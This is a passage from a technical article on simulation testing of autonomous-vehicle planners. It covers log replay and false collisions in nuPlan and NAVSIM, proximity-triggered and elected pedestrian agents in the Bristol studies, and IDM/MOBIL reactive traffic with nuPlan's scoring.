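A developer who knows the script can also tune the planner to it. Suppose a planner brakes fully once a pedestrian walking towards the car's path comes within 0.8 m of it. If the dummy moves at 5 km/h, it reaches that distance 0.9 s before the car would hit it without braking, and the car stops with 2.3 m to spare. If the dummy moves at 8 km/h, the same rule leaves only 0.56 s for braking. The car then hits the dummy at about 17 km/h, a failure that testing only at 5 km/h would not reveal.

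Palao, Schram and colleagues acknowledge in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems optimised for narrow test configurations may score well and then do worse under small, realistic variations. Euro NCAP's 2026 rating therefore uses many more configurations. The test with a braking car ahead used to have four cases, all with the same speeds and impact location. It now has 11 speed combinations and seven impact locations.

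About 80% of the score for frontal and lane departure collisions comes from a standard range of conditions, 10% from an extended range with higher speeds or smaller overlaps, and 10% from robustness layers, which add a variation such as the 8 km/h dummy to a standard test. For the layers that test decision and control, manufacturers predict how their car will perform, and Euro NCAP checks the predictions with randomly selected tests, in which the dummy still follows a fixed script.

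Manufacturers can still tune a system to the published ranges, but one that handles all of them is more likely to handle real roads, though it may still fail outside those ranges. Palao and colleagues' paper includes a working draft of the test matrix, which varies the CPNA pedestrian's speed, heading, starting position and clothing, and adds a second pedestrian who stands nearby. The draft doesn't include a pedestrian who stops halfway or turns back.

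### Replayed recordings

A recording may contain events that nobody would have thought to script. The nuPlan dataset holds 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, including double-parked cars and crowded pick-up points outside casinos. In a log replay, the planner takes the place of the human driver, and everyone else follows their recorded paths.

The main argument for replay is that the behaviour is real, so the tester doesn't need a model of how people drive, which could be wrong. Replay is also exactly repeatable if the simulator places the agents directly at their recorded positions. But the other drivers in the recording were responding to the human driver, whom the planner has replaced.

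Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a red light at 10 m/s, with the stop line 40 m ahead and another car 6 m behind. In the recording, the human driver held that speed for 2.75 s, then braked at 4 m/s² and stopped at the line. The driver behind braked equally hard 0.4 s later and stopped 2 m behind.

A more cautious planner now takes over and immediately starts braking at a gentle 1.25 m/s², which would also stop the ego vehicle at the line. The replayed car behind keeps going at 10 m/s, as it did in the recording, so the gap after t seconds is 6 − ½ × 1.25 × t² metres. After 3.1 s, just before the replayed car is due to brake, it hits the back of the ego vehicle at a relative speed of nearly 4 m/s.

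A real driver would have seen the brake lights and, by starting to brake at 2 m/s² one second later, would have stayed more than 4 m behind. The collision is false, and a tester who counts it will rank the cautious planner below one that brakes as late as the human did.

Replay can also hide a planner's faults. If the human driver in the recording pushed into a gap and the car behind made room, that car will make the same room for any planner that pushes in at the same moment. The test can't show what the planner would do if the other driver didn't make room.

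Replay is therefore sound only if the other road users would have moved the same way with the planner driving. This is true if the planner drives exactly as the human did, and it may be true of road users who had no reason to respond, such as oncoming traffic behind a barrier. *Towards learning-based planning* keeps pedestrians and cyclists on their recorded paths even when nuPlan's vehicles react, on the grounds that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. This avoids a bad model, but the condition can still fail, because many pedestrians step back from a car that isn't stopping.

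The condition also becomes harder to meet as the run goes on. If the planner's acceleration differs from the human's by a constant 1 m/s², their positions differ by 0.5 m after one second, 8 m after four and 50 m after ten. A tester can keep runs short, or end them once the ego vehicle is too far from the recorded path. Both methods end the test just as differences between the planner and the human driver start to appear. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) makes the ego vehicle depart from the recording to test whether simulated traffic responds sensibly.

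### How NAVSIM limits false collisions

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark built on replay, for planners that work directly from camera images or other sensor data. The planner receives real sensor data from the start of a scene and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then drives the ego vehicle along that path in steps of 0.1 s, while everyone else follows the recording. Nobody has to generate artificial camera images, because the planner never sees the results of its choice. A planner without random choices gets exactly the same score every time. That score is

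PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

The collision score (NC) is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. The drivable-area score (DAC) is 0 if any corner of the vehicle leaves the drivable area. EP measures the vehicle's progress. The time-to-collision score (TTC) is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.9 s, and the comfort score (C) is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

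The car behind hit the cautious planner at the red light after 3.1 s, within the four-second limit, but NAVSIM wouldn't count that collision against the planner. In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues count only collisions with a stationary object, collisions at the front of the ego vehicle, and collisions at its side while it is in an intersection or in more than one lane. The time-to-collision metric also excludes cars behind, so the cautious planner could lose points only for slow progress.

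Under this definition, a planner is also not at fault for braking sharply for no reason in front of another car, so planners gain little by looking behind them. A planner with only front-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100, while one that views the whole surroundings scored 84.0, and *NAVSIM* suggests the definition of fault as a reason for the small difference. Some false collisions still count. If the planner enters a junction earlier than the human did, it may hit a replayed car whose real driver would have waited, and this counts because the collision is at the front of the ego vehicle.

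The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes, in which a car that keeps its speed and heading does well, and scenes in which the human driver did badly. This filtering lowered the constant-speed car's score from 79 to 22 and raised the human drivers' score from 91 to 95.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduces NAVSIM v2. Background vehicles now follow the IDM, so the car behind at the red light could brake. Pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. The test also has a second stage, which begins four seconds into the scene and checks whether a planner that drifts off the recorded path can recover. The planner receives artificial camera images from several positions around the one the human driver reached, up to 2 m to either side, and plans again from each. The positions closest to where its first plan ended count most towards the second-stage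 score, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

To check the method, Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners' scores on the two-stage test with their scores in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. The two-stage scores explained 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), against 70% for the best single-stage test. The two-stage test needed an average of 13 planning decisions per scene, compared with 80 in the closed loop. The comparison is with another simulator, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that the scores predict performance on real roads.

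The first version of NAVSIM is still in use. *S2Planner* (2026) reports its results on it and notes that the score doesn't measure long closed-loop driving among reactive agents. Results labelled "NAVSIM v2" also need checking, because some may come from applying the new scoring formula to the old scenes without the second stage. Cao and colleagues discourage using the label for such results, but *PlanWAM* (2026) appears to do so.

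A planner can score well on either version of NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a planner's camera images with stored impressions from earlier drives at the same place. The planner had the road layout and its own speed and acceleration, but no view of the current traffic. It scored 91.1 on the first version, against 93.7 with cameras, and 45.0 on the second, against 46.7.

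Löwens and colleagues explain that the planner's starting speed and acceleration come from the recording, so if the human driver was already braking for a light, the planner can keep braking without detecting the light. The planner also drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense, which avoids many collisions within four seconds.

Replay alone can't explain the blind planner's success, since the planner did nearly as well when the vehicles reacted. A test in a simulator called RealEngine suggests that the cause is the lack of feedback. On 14 NAVSIM scenes with replayed traffic, the blind planner matched the one with cameras when each made a single plan. When both had to plan repeatedly in a closed loop, the blind planner scored 72.3 and the one with cameras scored 88.2. The scores were 28.1 and 53.8 in 21 tests with extra road users inserted into the scene, whose presence the blind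 planner could not have inferred from the recorded driver or the stored impressions.

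## Agents triggered by distance and agents elected by a coordinator

A scripted pedestrian that starts crossing at a fixed time can miss a car that arrives late. Starting the pedestrian when the car comes within a set distance is the smallest change that prevents this. Several pedestrians following this proximity rule may cross at once, so a coordinator can instead elect one to cross. Two studies from the University of Bristol compare both methods with random pedestrians.

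### The proximity rule

In the Bristol experiments of 2019, a proximity pedestrian walks along the pavement and starts to cross when the distance to the car, counted in cells, satisfies

|x − x_car| + |y − y_car| ≤ 15.

The rule still works well when the car arrives late. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1.5 m from the car's path, walks at 1.4 m/s and sets off when the car is 26 m away. The pedestrian reaches the path in 1.07 s. A car at 9 m/s covers 9.6 m in that time, so the pedestrian enters its path 16.4 m ahead, near the middle of the precondition zone. If the planner approaches at 8 m/s instead, the pedestrian enters the path 17.4 m ahead. That shifts the encounter by only 1 m, whereas a five-second timer would shift it by at least 5 m. For cases where timed events can't guarantee that everyone is in the right place, GeoScenario's *Scenario Orchestration* recommends a similar trigger, a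 marked point on the road that starts the pedestrian when the ego vehicle reaches it.

The threshold has to suit the length of the walk, though. To enter the path z metres ahead of the car, a pedestrian has to set off when the car is at a distance of

D = z + v·w/u,

where v is the car's speed, w the distance the pedestrian has to walk and u the walking speed. For a 1.5 m walk, any D between about 22 and 31 m puts the pedestrian in the zone. For a 4.5 m walk, D has to be between 41 and 50 m, so no single threshold works for both pedestrians. The zone is one second of driving deep, which means that one threshold can only serve pedestrians whose walks differ by less than a second, or 1.4 m.

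### Cars that stop short, and pedestrians who come late

A planner that stops early enough never sets off the trigger at all. The run then ends without a collision because nobody crossed.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LANTERN*, had to deal with this in a benchmark built on CARLA. They test whether driving software makes good use of a short written warning, for example about a pedestrian hidden behind a large vehicle, by running the same route with and without the warning. Software that takes the warning seriously may stop before it reaches the trigger, so the pedestrian would appear only in the run without the warning. They therefore set

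t_event = min(t_geom, t_warn + 2 s),

where t_geom is the moment at which the ego vehicle reaches the trigger and t_warn the moment at which the warning starts. The pedestrian steps out at the earlier of the two times. At a junction, the two-second countdown pauses while a red light or a queue holds the ego vehicle up.

This guarantees that the pedestrian crosses, but the encounter can be easier when the countdown starts the crossing, because the car is still short of the trigger and may already have stopped. The easier encounter is arguably fair, since the planner chose to slow down. If the log records which condition started the event, the tester can separate these runs from the ones in which the planner had to react quickly.

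A scenario author can let an agent that would otherwise arrive late adjust its speed on the way. ASAM's *Synchronized arrival to intersection* gives an example in OpenSCENARIO. The ego vehicle approaches a junction at 10 m/s while another car waits on the side road. Once they are less than 70 m apart, the other car regulates its speed so that both reach their marked points at the same moment, and it passes its own at 7 m/s. This keeps the two on a collision course even if the ego vehicle changes speed, so the other car responds to the planner for much longer than a proximity agent does. The response may be unhelpful, however, because when the planner slows down to give way, the other car also has to slow down so that they still arrive together. A real driver with a clear road would be unlikely to do this.

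### Electing one pedestrian

Election adds a step before the pedestrians act:

```
if nobody has been elected in this run:
    candidates = pedestrians within 15 cells of the car
    if there are any candidates:
        elected = the candidate nearest the car

for each pedestrian:
    if this is the elected one:  cross the road
    otherwise:                   walk on along the pavement
```

The version in CAV-Gym, a later Bristol simulator, uses voting. Each pedestrian votes to cross once it comes within range, but only one crosses.

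The nearest candidate isn't always the best one. Suppose the car covers 6 cells per tick and needs 8 to stop, the zone runs from 9 to 14 cells ahead, and each pedestrian walks one cell per tick and sees the car's latest position. Two pedestrians come within range on the same tick. Ana is 9 cells ahead of the car and 2 cells to the side of its path, a distance of 11. Ben is 13 cells ahead and 1 cell to the side, a distance of 14. The coordinator elects Ana because she is nearer. She takes one step, the car advances 6 cells, and her next step puts her in its path only 3 cells ahead, where no planner could avoid her. Ben would have stepped out 13 cells ahead, inside the zone, but he keeps walking because he wasn't elected.

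Under the proximity rule, both would have crossed, and Ben's crossing would have made the test a success. Chance and colleagues say proximity succeeds more often than election when there are two or more pedestrians because it lets every pedestrian make an attempt, while election allows only one attempt per run.

A coordinator could avoid electing Ana if it ranked candidates by where they would enter the car's path. A pedestrian d cells ahead of the car and a cells to the side enters the path d − 6(a − 1) cells ahead of it, which is 3 for Ana and 13 for Ben. If no candidate would enter the path within the zone, the coordinator can wait for the next tick. It would also need to consider pedestrians further away, because somebody 2 cells to the side has to set off when the car is 15 to 20 cells back. The prediction assumes the car keeps its speed, so it works best against a planner that ignores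 people on the pavement.

Ties are common on a grid. The car moves 6 cells per tick, so a pedestrian who has just come within range is at one of six distances, from 10 to 15. Two pedestrians who come within range on the same tick tie about one time in six. The choice between them can decide the outcome, since a pedestrian 12 cells ahead and 2 to the side ties with Ben but would step out too late. Chance and colleagues don't give a rule for ties. A random choice with its own seed is fairer than taking the first name on the program's list, and just as repeatable.

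A single intruder looks more natural than several strangers stepping out together, and makes it clearer whom the planner braked for. But families and school groups cross together, and tests with a single intruder can't expose a planner that loses track of the second person in a group. To find that fault, a tester can let the coordinator elect two intruders.

### The 2019 experiment

Chance and colleagues compared four pedestrian behaviours (random, constrained random, proximity and election) on a grid of 12 by 66 cells. They placed between 1 and 20 pedestrians on the pavements, leaving out places from which nobody could reach the car's path in time. Every behaviour started from the same list of positions. They ran each behaviour 1,000 times for each number of pedestrians and counted a run as a success if a pedestrian entered the precondition zone, meaning the car was between 1.33 and 2.33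 s away. The Trustworthy Systems Lab at Bristol has published the program, CAV-MAS, which lets users change the speeds, road size and number of pedestrians.

Chance and colleagues give these results for three pedestrians:

| Behaviour | Success | Average ticks to a success | CPU time for the pedestrians' actions | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.7% | 9.11 | 0.09 s | 23 |
| Constrained random | 56.0% | 8.83 | 0.08 s | 82 |
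| Proximity | 85.5% | 6.79 | 0.37 s | 86 |
| Election | 71.7% | 6.59 | 0.49 s | 235 |

Proximity takes only four more lines of code than constrained random and raises the success rate by nearly 30 percentage points. Election needs almost three times as much code as proximity, and its success rate is 14 points lower. That difference is far too large to be chance, since its standard error is under 2 points with 1,000 runs each.

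Proximity pedestrians use about four times as much processor time as random ones, but they can still reduce the total processor time per success because they need fewer ticks. Counting failed runs, which last 11 ticks each, the tester simulates about 24 ticks per success with random pedestrians, 11 with election and 9 with proximity. If a tick takes as much processor time in a failed run as in a successful one, proximity uses less time per success than random when the rest of the simulation takes more than about 16 milliseconds per tick. A grid probably takes less than that, while a simulator that renders camera images and runs a full planner probably takes more.

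With three pedestrians, a success rate of 85.5% corresponds to about 47% for each one if they succeed independently. Election has a higher rate than a single pedestrian would, at 71.7%, even though only one pedestrian crosses. Having more candidates evidently helps the coordinator, even if it sometimes chooses poorly. With only one pedestrian, the two rules are the same because there is only one candidate. Chance and colleagues nevertheless found election 2.2% ahead in that case, which random variation could explain. The advantage of both rules over random behaviour shrinks as the number of pedestrians rises, and the success rates converge when there are many.

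The evidence that election is more natural is weaker than the evidence on success rates. Chance and colleagues gave each pedestrian 100 points for entering the zone, then deducted 1 point for every tick and another 5 for every tick in the road. Proximity and election did not differ significantly on this score. A later talk by Chance, *Automated Approaches to Test Generation in Simulation-based Verification* (2022), gives realism scores of 0.83 for election, 0.78 for proximity and 0.56 for random pedestrians. But a score based mainly on time in the road doesn't measure whether three people stepping out together looks odd, and nobody compared the pedestrians with recordings of real ones. The 2019 paper also combines the score with the success rate. Its table puts election far ahead on this combined measure, but its text ranks proximity higher with two to four pedestrians, so the measure doesn't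 establish which method is better.

### Pedestrians that learn when to cross

A tester has to choose the 15-cell threshold by hand. Chance later replaced it with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent estimates the total reward Q(s, a) that it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

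Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much future rewards count. With the 2019 scores as rewards, a pedestrian who steps straight into the zone earns 100 − 1 − 5 = 94 points, while one who steps out and misses it only loses points. Over many attempts, stepping out at the right moment comes to have a higher estimated value than the alternatives.

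Chance's pedestrians describe the state by a few features, such as whether the car is moving towards them, to avoid storing a value for every possible arrangement of the grid. They learned in about ten episodes. With three pedestrians, they succeeded in 94.4% of runs, but they needed 1.71 s of processor time, more than four times as much as proximity pedestrians. The program had 251 lines, only slightly longer than the one for election.

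Chance et al. also let the program learn good starting positions from earlier successes. This raised the success rate by 5.0% for random pedestrians, 10.8% for proximity and 13.3% for election. Election may gain the most because it can't try again if the elected agent is badly placed. Learning the positions also increased processor time by about half for proximity and two-fifths for election.

### Planning a crossing by predictive control

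CAV-Gym replaces the grid with continuous positions and adds features such as pedestrian crossings, a bus stop and road users hidden from view. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, used it to compare six kinds of pedestrian. One of them uses model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, an MPC agent predicts how the scene will develop over the next T seconds and looks for the path P(t) with the lowest cost,

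w₁ ∫₀ᵀ ‖P(t) − C(t)‖ dt + w₂ ∫₀ᵀ 1{P(t) ∈ R} dt + w₃ Σᵢ 1{‖θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ‖ > ε}.

C(t) is the car's position, R is the road and θᵢ is the pedestrian's direction at step i. The first term penalises distance from the car, the second penalises being in the road, and the third penalises changes of direction larger than a small amount ε. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. Suppose stepping into the road for two seconds would bring the pedestrian one metre closer to the car on average. That reduces the first term by 2w₁ and adds 2w₂ to the second, so the pedestrian crosses only if w₁ is larger than w₂. If the tester sets w₂ too high, all the pedestrians stay on the pavement.

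None of the three terms rewards leaving the car enough room to stop. The cost falls as the pedestrian gets closer to the car, so the lowest-cost path may well lead to a collision that no planner could avoid. A term for the distance to the precondition zone, rather than to the car, would suit the purpose of the test better.

Franco-Vivo ran five batches of 100 tests for each kind of pedestrian and each number of pedestrians from one to five, again counting a test as a success when a pedestrian entered the zone. The table also shows the success rate expected for five pedestrians if they acted independently, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the success rate for one pedestrian.

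| Pedestrian | Success with one | Success with five | Predicted for five | CPU time, one and five (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% | 18% | 0.7 and 8.2 |
| Constrained random | 5.6% | 29.8% | 25% | 0.7 and 7.9 |
| Proximity | 11.2% | 38.6% | 45% | 2.8 and 10.4 |
| Election | 11.2% | 34.0% | Only one crosses | 2.8 and 10.9 |
| Q-learning | 16.0% | 40.2% | 58% | 5.0 and 13.3 |
| MPC | 14.1% | 37.0% | 53% | 10.3 and 24.6 |

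Each success rate comes from only 500 tests, so the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way at 16% and 4 points at 40%. Q-learning and MPC are therefore too close to rank, and so are Q-learning and proximity when there are five pedestrians. (The 14.1% for MPC would be 70.5 successes out of 500, so at least one of the published numbers must be slightly wrong.) The data are enough to show that all four directed kinds of pedestrian succeed more often than purely random ones, at least when there are few pedestrians.

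The success rates are much lower than on the grid, where three proximity pedestrians succeeded in 85.5% of runs. The simulator and its settings changed between the two studies, so a success rate depends on the whole set-up, not only on the proximity rule.

The difference between the formula and the observed rate could be chance for random, constrained random and proximity pedestrians, but it is too large to be chance for Q-learning and MPC pedestrians. Five Q-learning pedestrians succeeded about as often as three independent ones would have, possibly because they all follow the same policy, so when one misjudges the car, several do. They may also get in each other's way. Franco-Vivo doesn't test either explanation.

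A tester who adds clever pedestrians to a run should therefore expect less from each extra one than the formula predicts. If the published processor times are for a whole test, five Q-learning pedestrians in one run use about 33 ms of processor time per success, compared with 31 ms for single pedestrians in separate runs. Putting them in the same run does not reduce the pedestrians' own computation, but it reduces the number of runs per success from about six to two and a half, which matters if each run takes a lot of time or money.

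Franco-Vivo also measured coverage, including how many different situations the tests produced and how many different actions the pedestrians took. Random pedestrians had by far the highest action coverage, mostly because they behave erratically. Proximity and election pedestrians had the lowest, because they can do little except walk along and cross. With few pedestrians, the more capable kinds covered fewer situations, because a test stops as soon as someone enters the zone, and their tests stopped earliest. A tester who judged the pedestrians by coverage alone would choose the random ones, even though they succeed least often.

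With five pedestrians, MPC scored highest on CAV-Gym's measure of natural behaviour (−3.7), followed by Q-learning (−4.6), election (−6.3), proximity (−8.3) and random (−20.6). Franco-Vivo concludes that MPC pedestrians behave most like people, and recommends Q-learning when computing time matters more. But MPC is designed to minimise time in the road and changes of direction, so if CAV-Gym's score penalises time in the road, as the 2019 score did, MPC leads partly because it optimises something the score measures. This study, too, lacks a comparison with recordings of real pedestrians, which would settle the question.

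### When the car can respond

Neither Bristol study scored the car's response, and in the 2019 experiment the car never brakes or turns, so the success rates are not evidence that proximity pedestrians find more faults in a planner than random ones do. It seems likely that they would if the planner brakes too late, but less likely if it crashes when a pedestrian walks in circles, since only the random pedestrian would do that.

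The rates would also change with a planner in the car. Suppose the 12 m stopping distance at 9 m/s consists of 6 m before the brakes act and 6 m of braking. A planner that slows to 6 m/s beside a busy pavement can then stop in 6.7 m, and its precondition zone runs from 6.7 to 12.7 m. The pedestrian who sets off when the car is 26 m away now enters its path 19.6 m ahead, well beyond the zone. The encounter is easy for the careful planner, and the tester has to count the run as one in which the situation didn't arise.

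This makes planners harder to compare. For example, a fast planner might meet the situation in 855 of 1,000 runs and hit the pedestrian in 17 of them, while a slower planner meets it in 400 of 1,000 runs and hits the pedestrian in 12. The slower planner has a lower collision rate per run (1.2% against 1.7%) but a higher rate per situation (3% against 2%). It avoids the situation more often but handles it worse, and a tester needs to report both rates to show this.

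In the talk, Chance describes moving the trained pedestrians into CARLA, where the real controller of a driverless pod called CAPRI drove the vehicle. The talk has no figures on how the pod responded.

### Electing the cars that may react

A coordinator can also decide which agents are allowed to respond to the planner. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, add learned traffic to the nuPlan benchmark. Their vehicles use a diffusion model, which generates a path by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. To save computation, and to keep the generated traffic from drifting away from real driving, only some vehicles use the model. The coordinator gives each vehicle i a score,

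Iᵢ = w_d·exp(−dᵢ/d₀) + w_v·|vᵢ|/max|v| + w_h·(1 − |cos Δθᵢ|),

where dᵢ is its distance from the ego vehicle, d₀ a distance threshold, vᵢ its velocity relative to the ego vehicle and Δθᵢ the difference in heading. The k vehicles with the highest scores react, and all the others replay their recordings.

Peng and colleagues don't publish the weights, the threshold or k. In this example, all three weights are 1, the threshold is 20 m, k is 2, and the ego vehicle approaches a junction at 10 m/s.

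| Vehicle | Distance | Relative speed | Heading difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right at 8 m/s | 20 m | 12.8 m/s | 90° | 0.37 + 0.64 + 1 = 2.01 |
| Oncoming at 10 m/s | 30 m | 20 m/s | 180° | 0.22 + 1 + 0 = 1.22 |
| Parked, facing the same way | 8 m | 10 m/s | 0° | 0.67 + 0.50 + 0 = 1.17 |
| Following at 10 m/s | 6 m | 0 m/s | 0° | 0.74 + 0 + 0 = 0.74 |
| Ahead at 8 m/s | 12 m | 2 m/s | 0° | 0.55 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.65 |

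The coordinator elects the crossing and oncoming cars. The crossing car is a good choice, since it and the planner must work out which goes first. But the car behind, which is the nearest of all, replays its recording. If the planner brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, that car runs into it, just as the replayed car did at the red light. Raising k to 3 alone gives the third place to a parked car. Also setting the distance weight to 2 gives that place to the car behind, which can then brake.

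The formula also treats approaching and departing vehicles alike. An oncoming car that has already passed the ego vehicle and is 30 m behind it still scores 1.22, and could be selected instead of a car that the planner is about to meet. A poor choice is more serious in nuPlan-R than in the Bristol experiments, where the tester loses a run if the coordinator elects the wrong pedestrian. If nuPlan-R's coordinator leaves out the wrong car, the tester may record a collision that a real driver would have prevented.

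Peng and colleagues compared their traffic model with Nexus, the diffusion model on which theirs is based, in eight-second simulations of difficult scenes. Collisions with the ego vehicle fell from 1.75% with Nexus to 1.45%, and the share of vehicles leaving the road fell from 5.53% to 4.79%. They take this as a sign that the selection and the smoothing of generated paths help, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. Some of the gain may also come from generating fewer paths, because a replayed vehicle leaves the road only if the recorded one did.

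## Rule-based traffic that reacts to the planner

A replayed car can run into a planner that brakes earlier than the recorded driver did. The simplest remedy is to give the car a rule for when to brake, and simulators often use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced the model in 2000 in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to explain how jams form on German motorways. Their simulations had a single lane, so they did not include cars cutting in.

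### The formula

The IDM sets a vehicle's acceleration to

a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v is the vehicle's speed, s is the bumper-to-bumper gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv is how fast that gap is closing. The other symbols describe the driver, with a as the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed, and s\* the desired gap. The desired gap is the sum of a distance s₀ for standing traffic, the distance vT that the vehicle covers in the preferred time gap T, and an allowance when the gap is closing. The allowance depends on b, the braking that the driver finds comfortable.

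On an empty road, the last term in the brackets is close to zero. The vehicle starts with acceleration a, still has 94% of that acceleration at half its desired speed v₀, and stops accelerating at v₀. When another vehicle is ahead, the last term produces the braking. This term is squared, so halving the gap quadruples it.

The closing-speed allowance is the "intelligent" part of the IDM. A vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle must brake at v²/(2s) to stop just in time. When the allowance dominates the desired gap, the IDM brakes at the square of this required deceleration, divided by b. If b = 2 m/s², a driver who needs 1 m/s² brakes at only 0.5 m/s², so the required deceleration rises towards 2 m/s². A driver who needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8 m/s², which brings it down towards 2 m/s². Treiber and colleagues credit this behaviour with keeping the model free of collisions.

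### A car cuts in

Suppose an IDM car has a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, T = 1.5 s and s₀ = 2 m, and is driving at 10 m/s. The ego vehicle moves into the lane in front of it at the same speed. The gap isn't closing, so the desired gap is 2 + 10 × 1.5 = 17 m. If the ego vehicle leaves a gap of 10 m, the acceleration is

1 − (10/15)⁴ − (17/10)² = 1 − 0.20 − 2.89 ≈ −2.1 m/s².

If it leaves 5 m, the last term becomes 11.56 and the acceleration is about −10.8 m/s².

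The first figure is ordinary braking, but the second is harder than most drivers would brake and probably harder than the car could. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, take 8 m/s² as the physical limit. They explain that the IDM brakes for the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes to a standstill, whereas people trust that it won't without a reason.

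They simulated a car cutting in 10 m ahead at 80 km/h, again with both cars at the same speed, and the IDM car's braking reached the 8 m/s² limit. Their corrected model also calculates how much braking would be enough if the vehicle ahead kept its current acceleration. When that is much less than the IDM value, the car brakes at little more than b. In the same test, the corrected model's braking stayed within 2 m/s². With b = 2 m/s², the correction would reduce the braking in the 5 m example from 10.8 to about 2.1 m/s².

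The follower's reaction also depends on the ego vehicle's speed as it merges. With a 10 m gap, the original formula gives the follower an acceleration of −5.0 m/s² if the ego vehicle enters at 8 m/s, but only −0.2 m/s² if it enters at 12 m/s.

*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) suggests parameters for several types of driver. The last column below shows how hard each type would brake for the cut-in at equal speeds with a 10 m gap, if all of them wanted to drive at 15 m/s.

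| Driver | T | s₀ | a | b | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.5 s | 2 m | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| Timid | 1.8 s | 4 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 1.0 s | 1 m | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| Truck | 2.0 s | 4 m | 0.7 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |

The aggressive driver brakes least because it accepts a short gap. But no choice of parameters makes an IDM driver speed up to shut the ego vehicle out, since the formula doesn't include the ego vehicle until it is the vehicle ahead.

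### Changing lanes

The IDM controls only speed, so agents that change lanes need a second rule. A common one is MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"). It uses the IDM or a similar model to predict the acceleration of each vehicle involved, with and without the lane change, and then applies two conditions.

The first is safety. The new follower must not have to brake harder than about 4 m/s², which in the equal-speed example rules out any gap shorter than 7.8 m. The second is that the change must be worthwhile:

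own gain + p × (neighbours' gain) > threshold,

where the gains are changes in acceleration and p is the driver's politeness. Suppose a driver stuck behind a truck would gain 1.1 m/s² by changing lanes, and the new follower would lose 2.4 m/s². With p = 0.2 the total is about 0.6, and the driver changes lanes if the threshold is lower than that. With p = 1 the total is −1.3, and the driver stays.

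An agent using MOBIL checks the next lane before moving over, but it doesn't detect when another vehicle is about to move into its own lane.

### nuPlan's reactive vehicles

nuPlan leaves lane changes out and keeps its reactive vehicles on the centrelines of their lanes. Each one starts with the position and speed it had in the recording. At every tick, the simulator finds a path for it on the map, widens the path to the width of the vehicle, and looks for the nearest object that is in this strip or could enter it. That object becomes the vehicle ahead in the IDM formula. Pedestrians and cyclists keep replaying their recordings.

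The strip is necessary because the nearest object is often a car in the next lane, but the strip also excludes cars that are about to merge. As a partial remedy, *Towards learning-based planning* describes lengthening every object's outline in proportion to its speed, so that the outline of a car approaching a merge enters the strip earlier and the agent gives way sooner.

Starting from recorded positions can make IDM cars brake hard immediately, because real drivers often follow less than a second behind the car ahead and the IDM treats such a gap as an emergency. With the parameters of the cut-in example, a car that the recording places 6 m behind another at 10 m/s brakes at about 7 m/s² on the first tick, although nothing has happened. It then drops back until it is about 19 m behind, where the formula gives zero acceleration. The larger gap makes it easier for a planner to merge.

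nuPlan's developers also tried to control the traffic with LaneGCN, a learned model built to forecast motion. It predicted each vehicle separately, so the predicted paths sometimes collided, and it was slow enough that they had to limit the number of agents.

### The closed-loop score

nuPlan gives each run a score between 0 and 1, which many papers multiply by 100. The score starts from a weighted average,

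(5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16.

Progress is measured against the human driver's progress in the same scene. The speed-limit score falls as violations get longer or larger. Time to collision and comfort are pass or fail, and a single jerk outside the normal human range is enough to fail on comfort. The simulator then multiplies the average by four factors, which can halve it or set it to zero:

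| Factor | Halves the score | Sets it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that are the planner's fault | One collision with an object such as a cone | Any with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several with objects |
| Drivable area | – | Leaving it |
| Driving direction | 2 to 6 m against oncoming traffic | More than 6 m |
| Minimum progress | – | Hardly moving towards the destination |

Suppose a planner makes 80% of the human driver's progress, fails on comfort and is otherwise perfect. Its score is (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16, or 81 out of 100. If it also clips a traffic cone, the score drops to 41, and if it is at fault for touching a pedestrian, the score is zero. A benchmark's result is the average score over all its scenes.

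nuPlan assigns fault much as NAVSIM does, so the planner isn't at fault if another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind. None of the metrics records how hard the other drivers had to brake.

### Followers that forgive and followers that can't see

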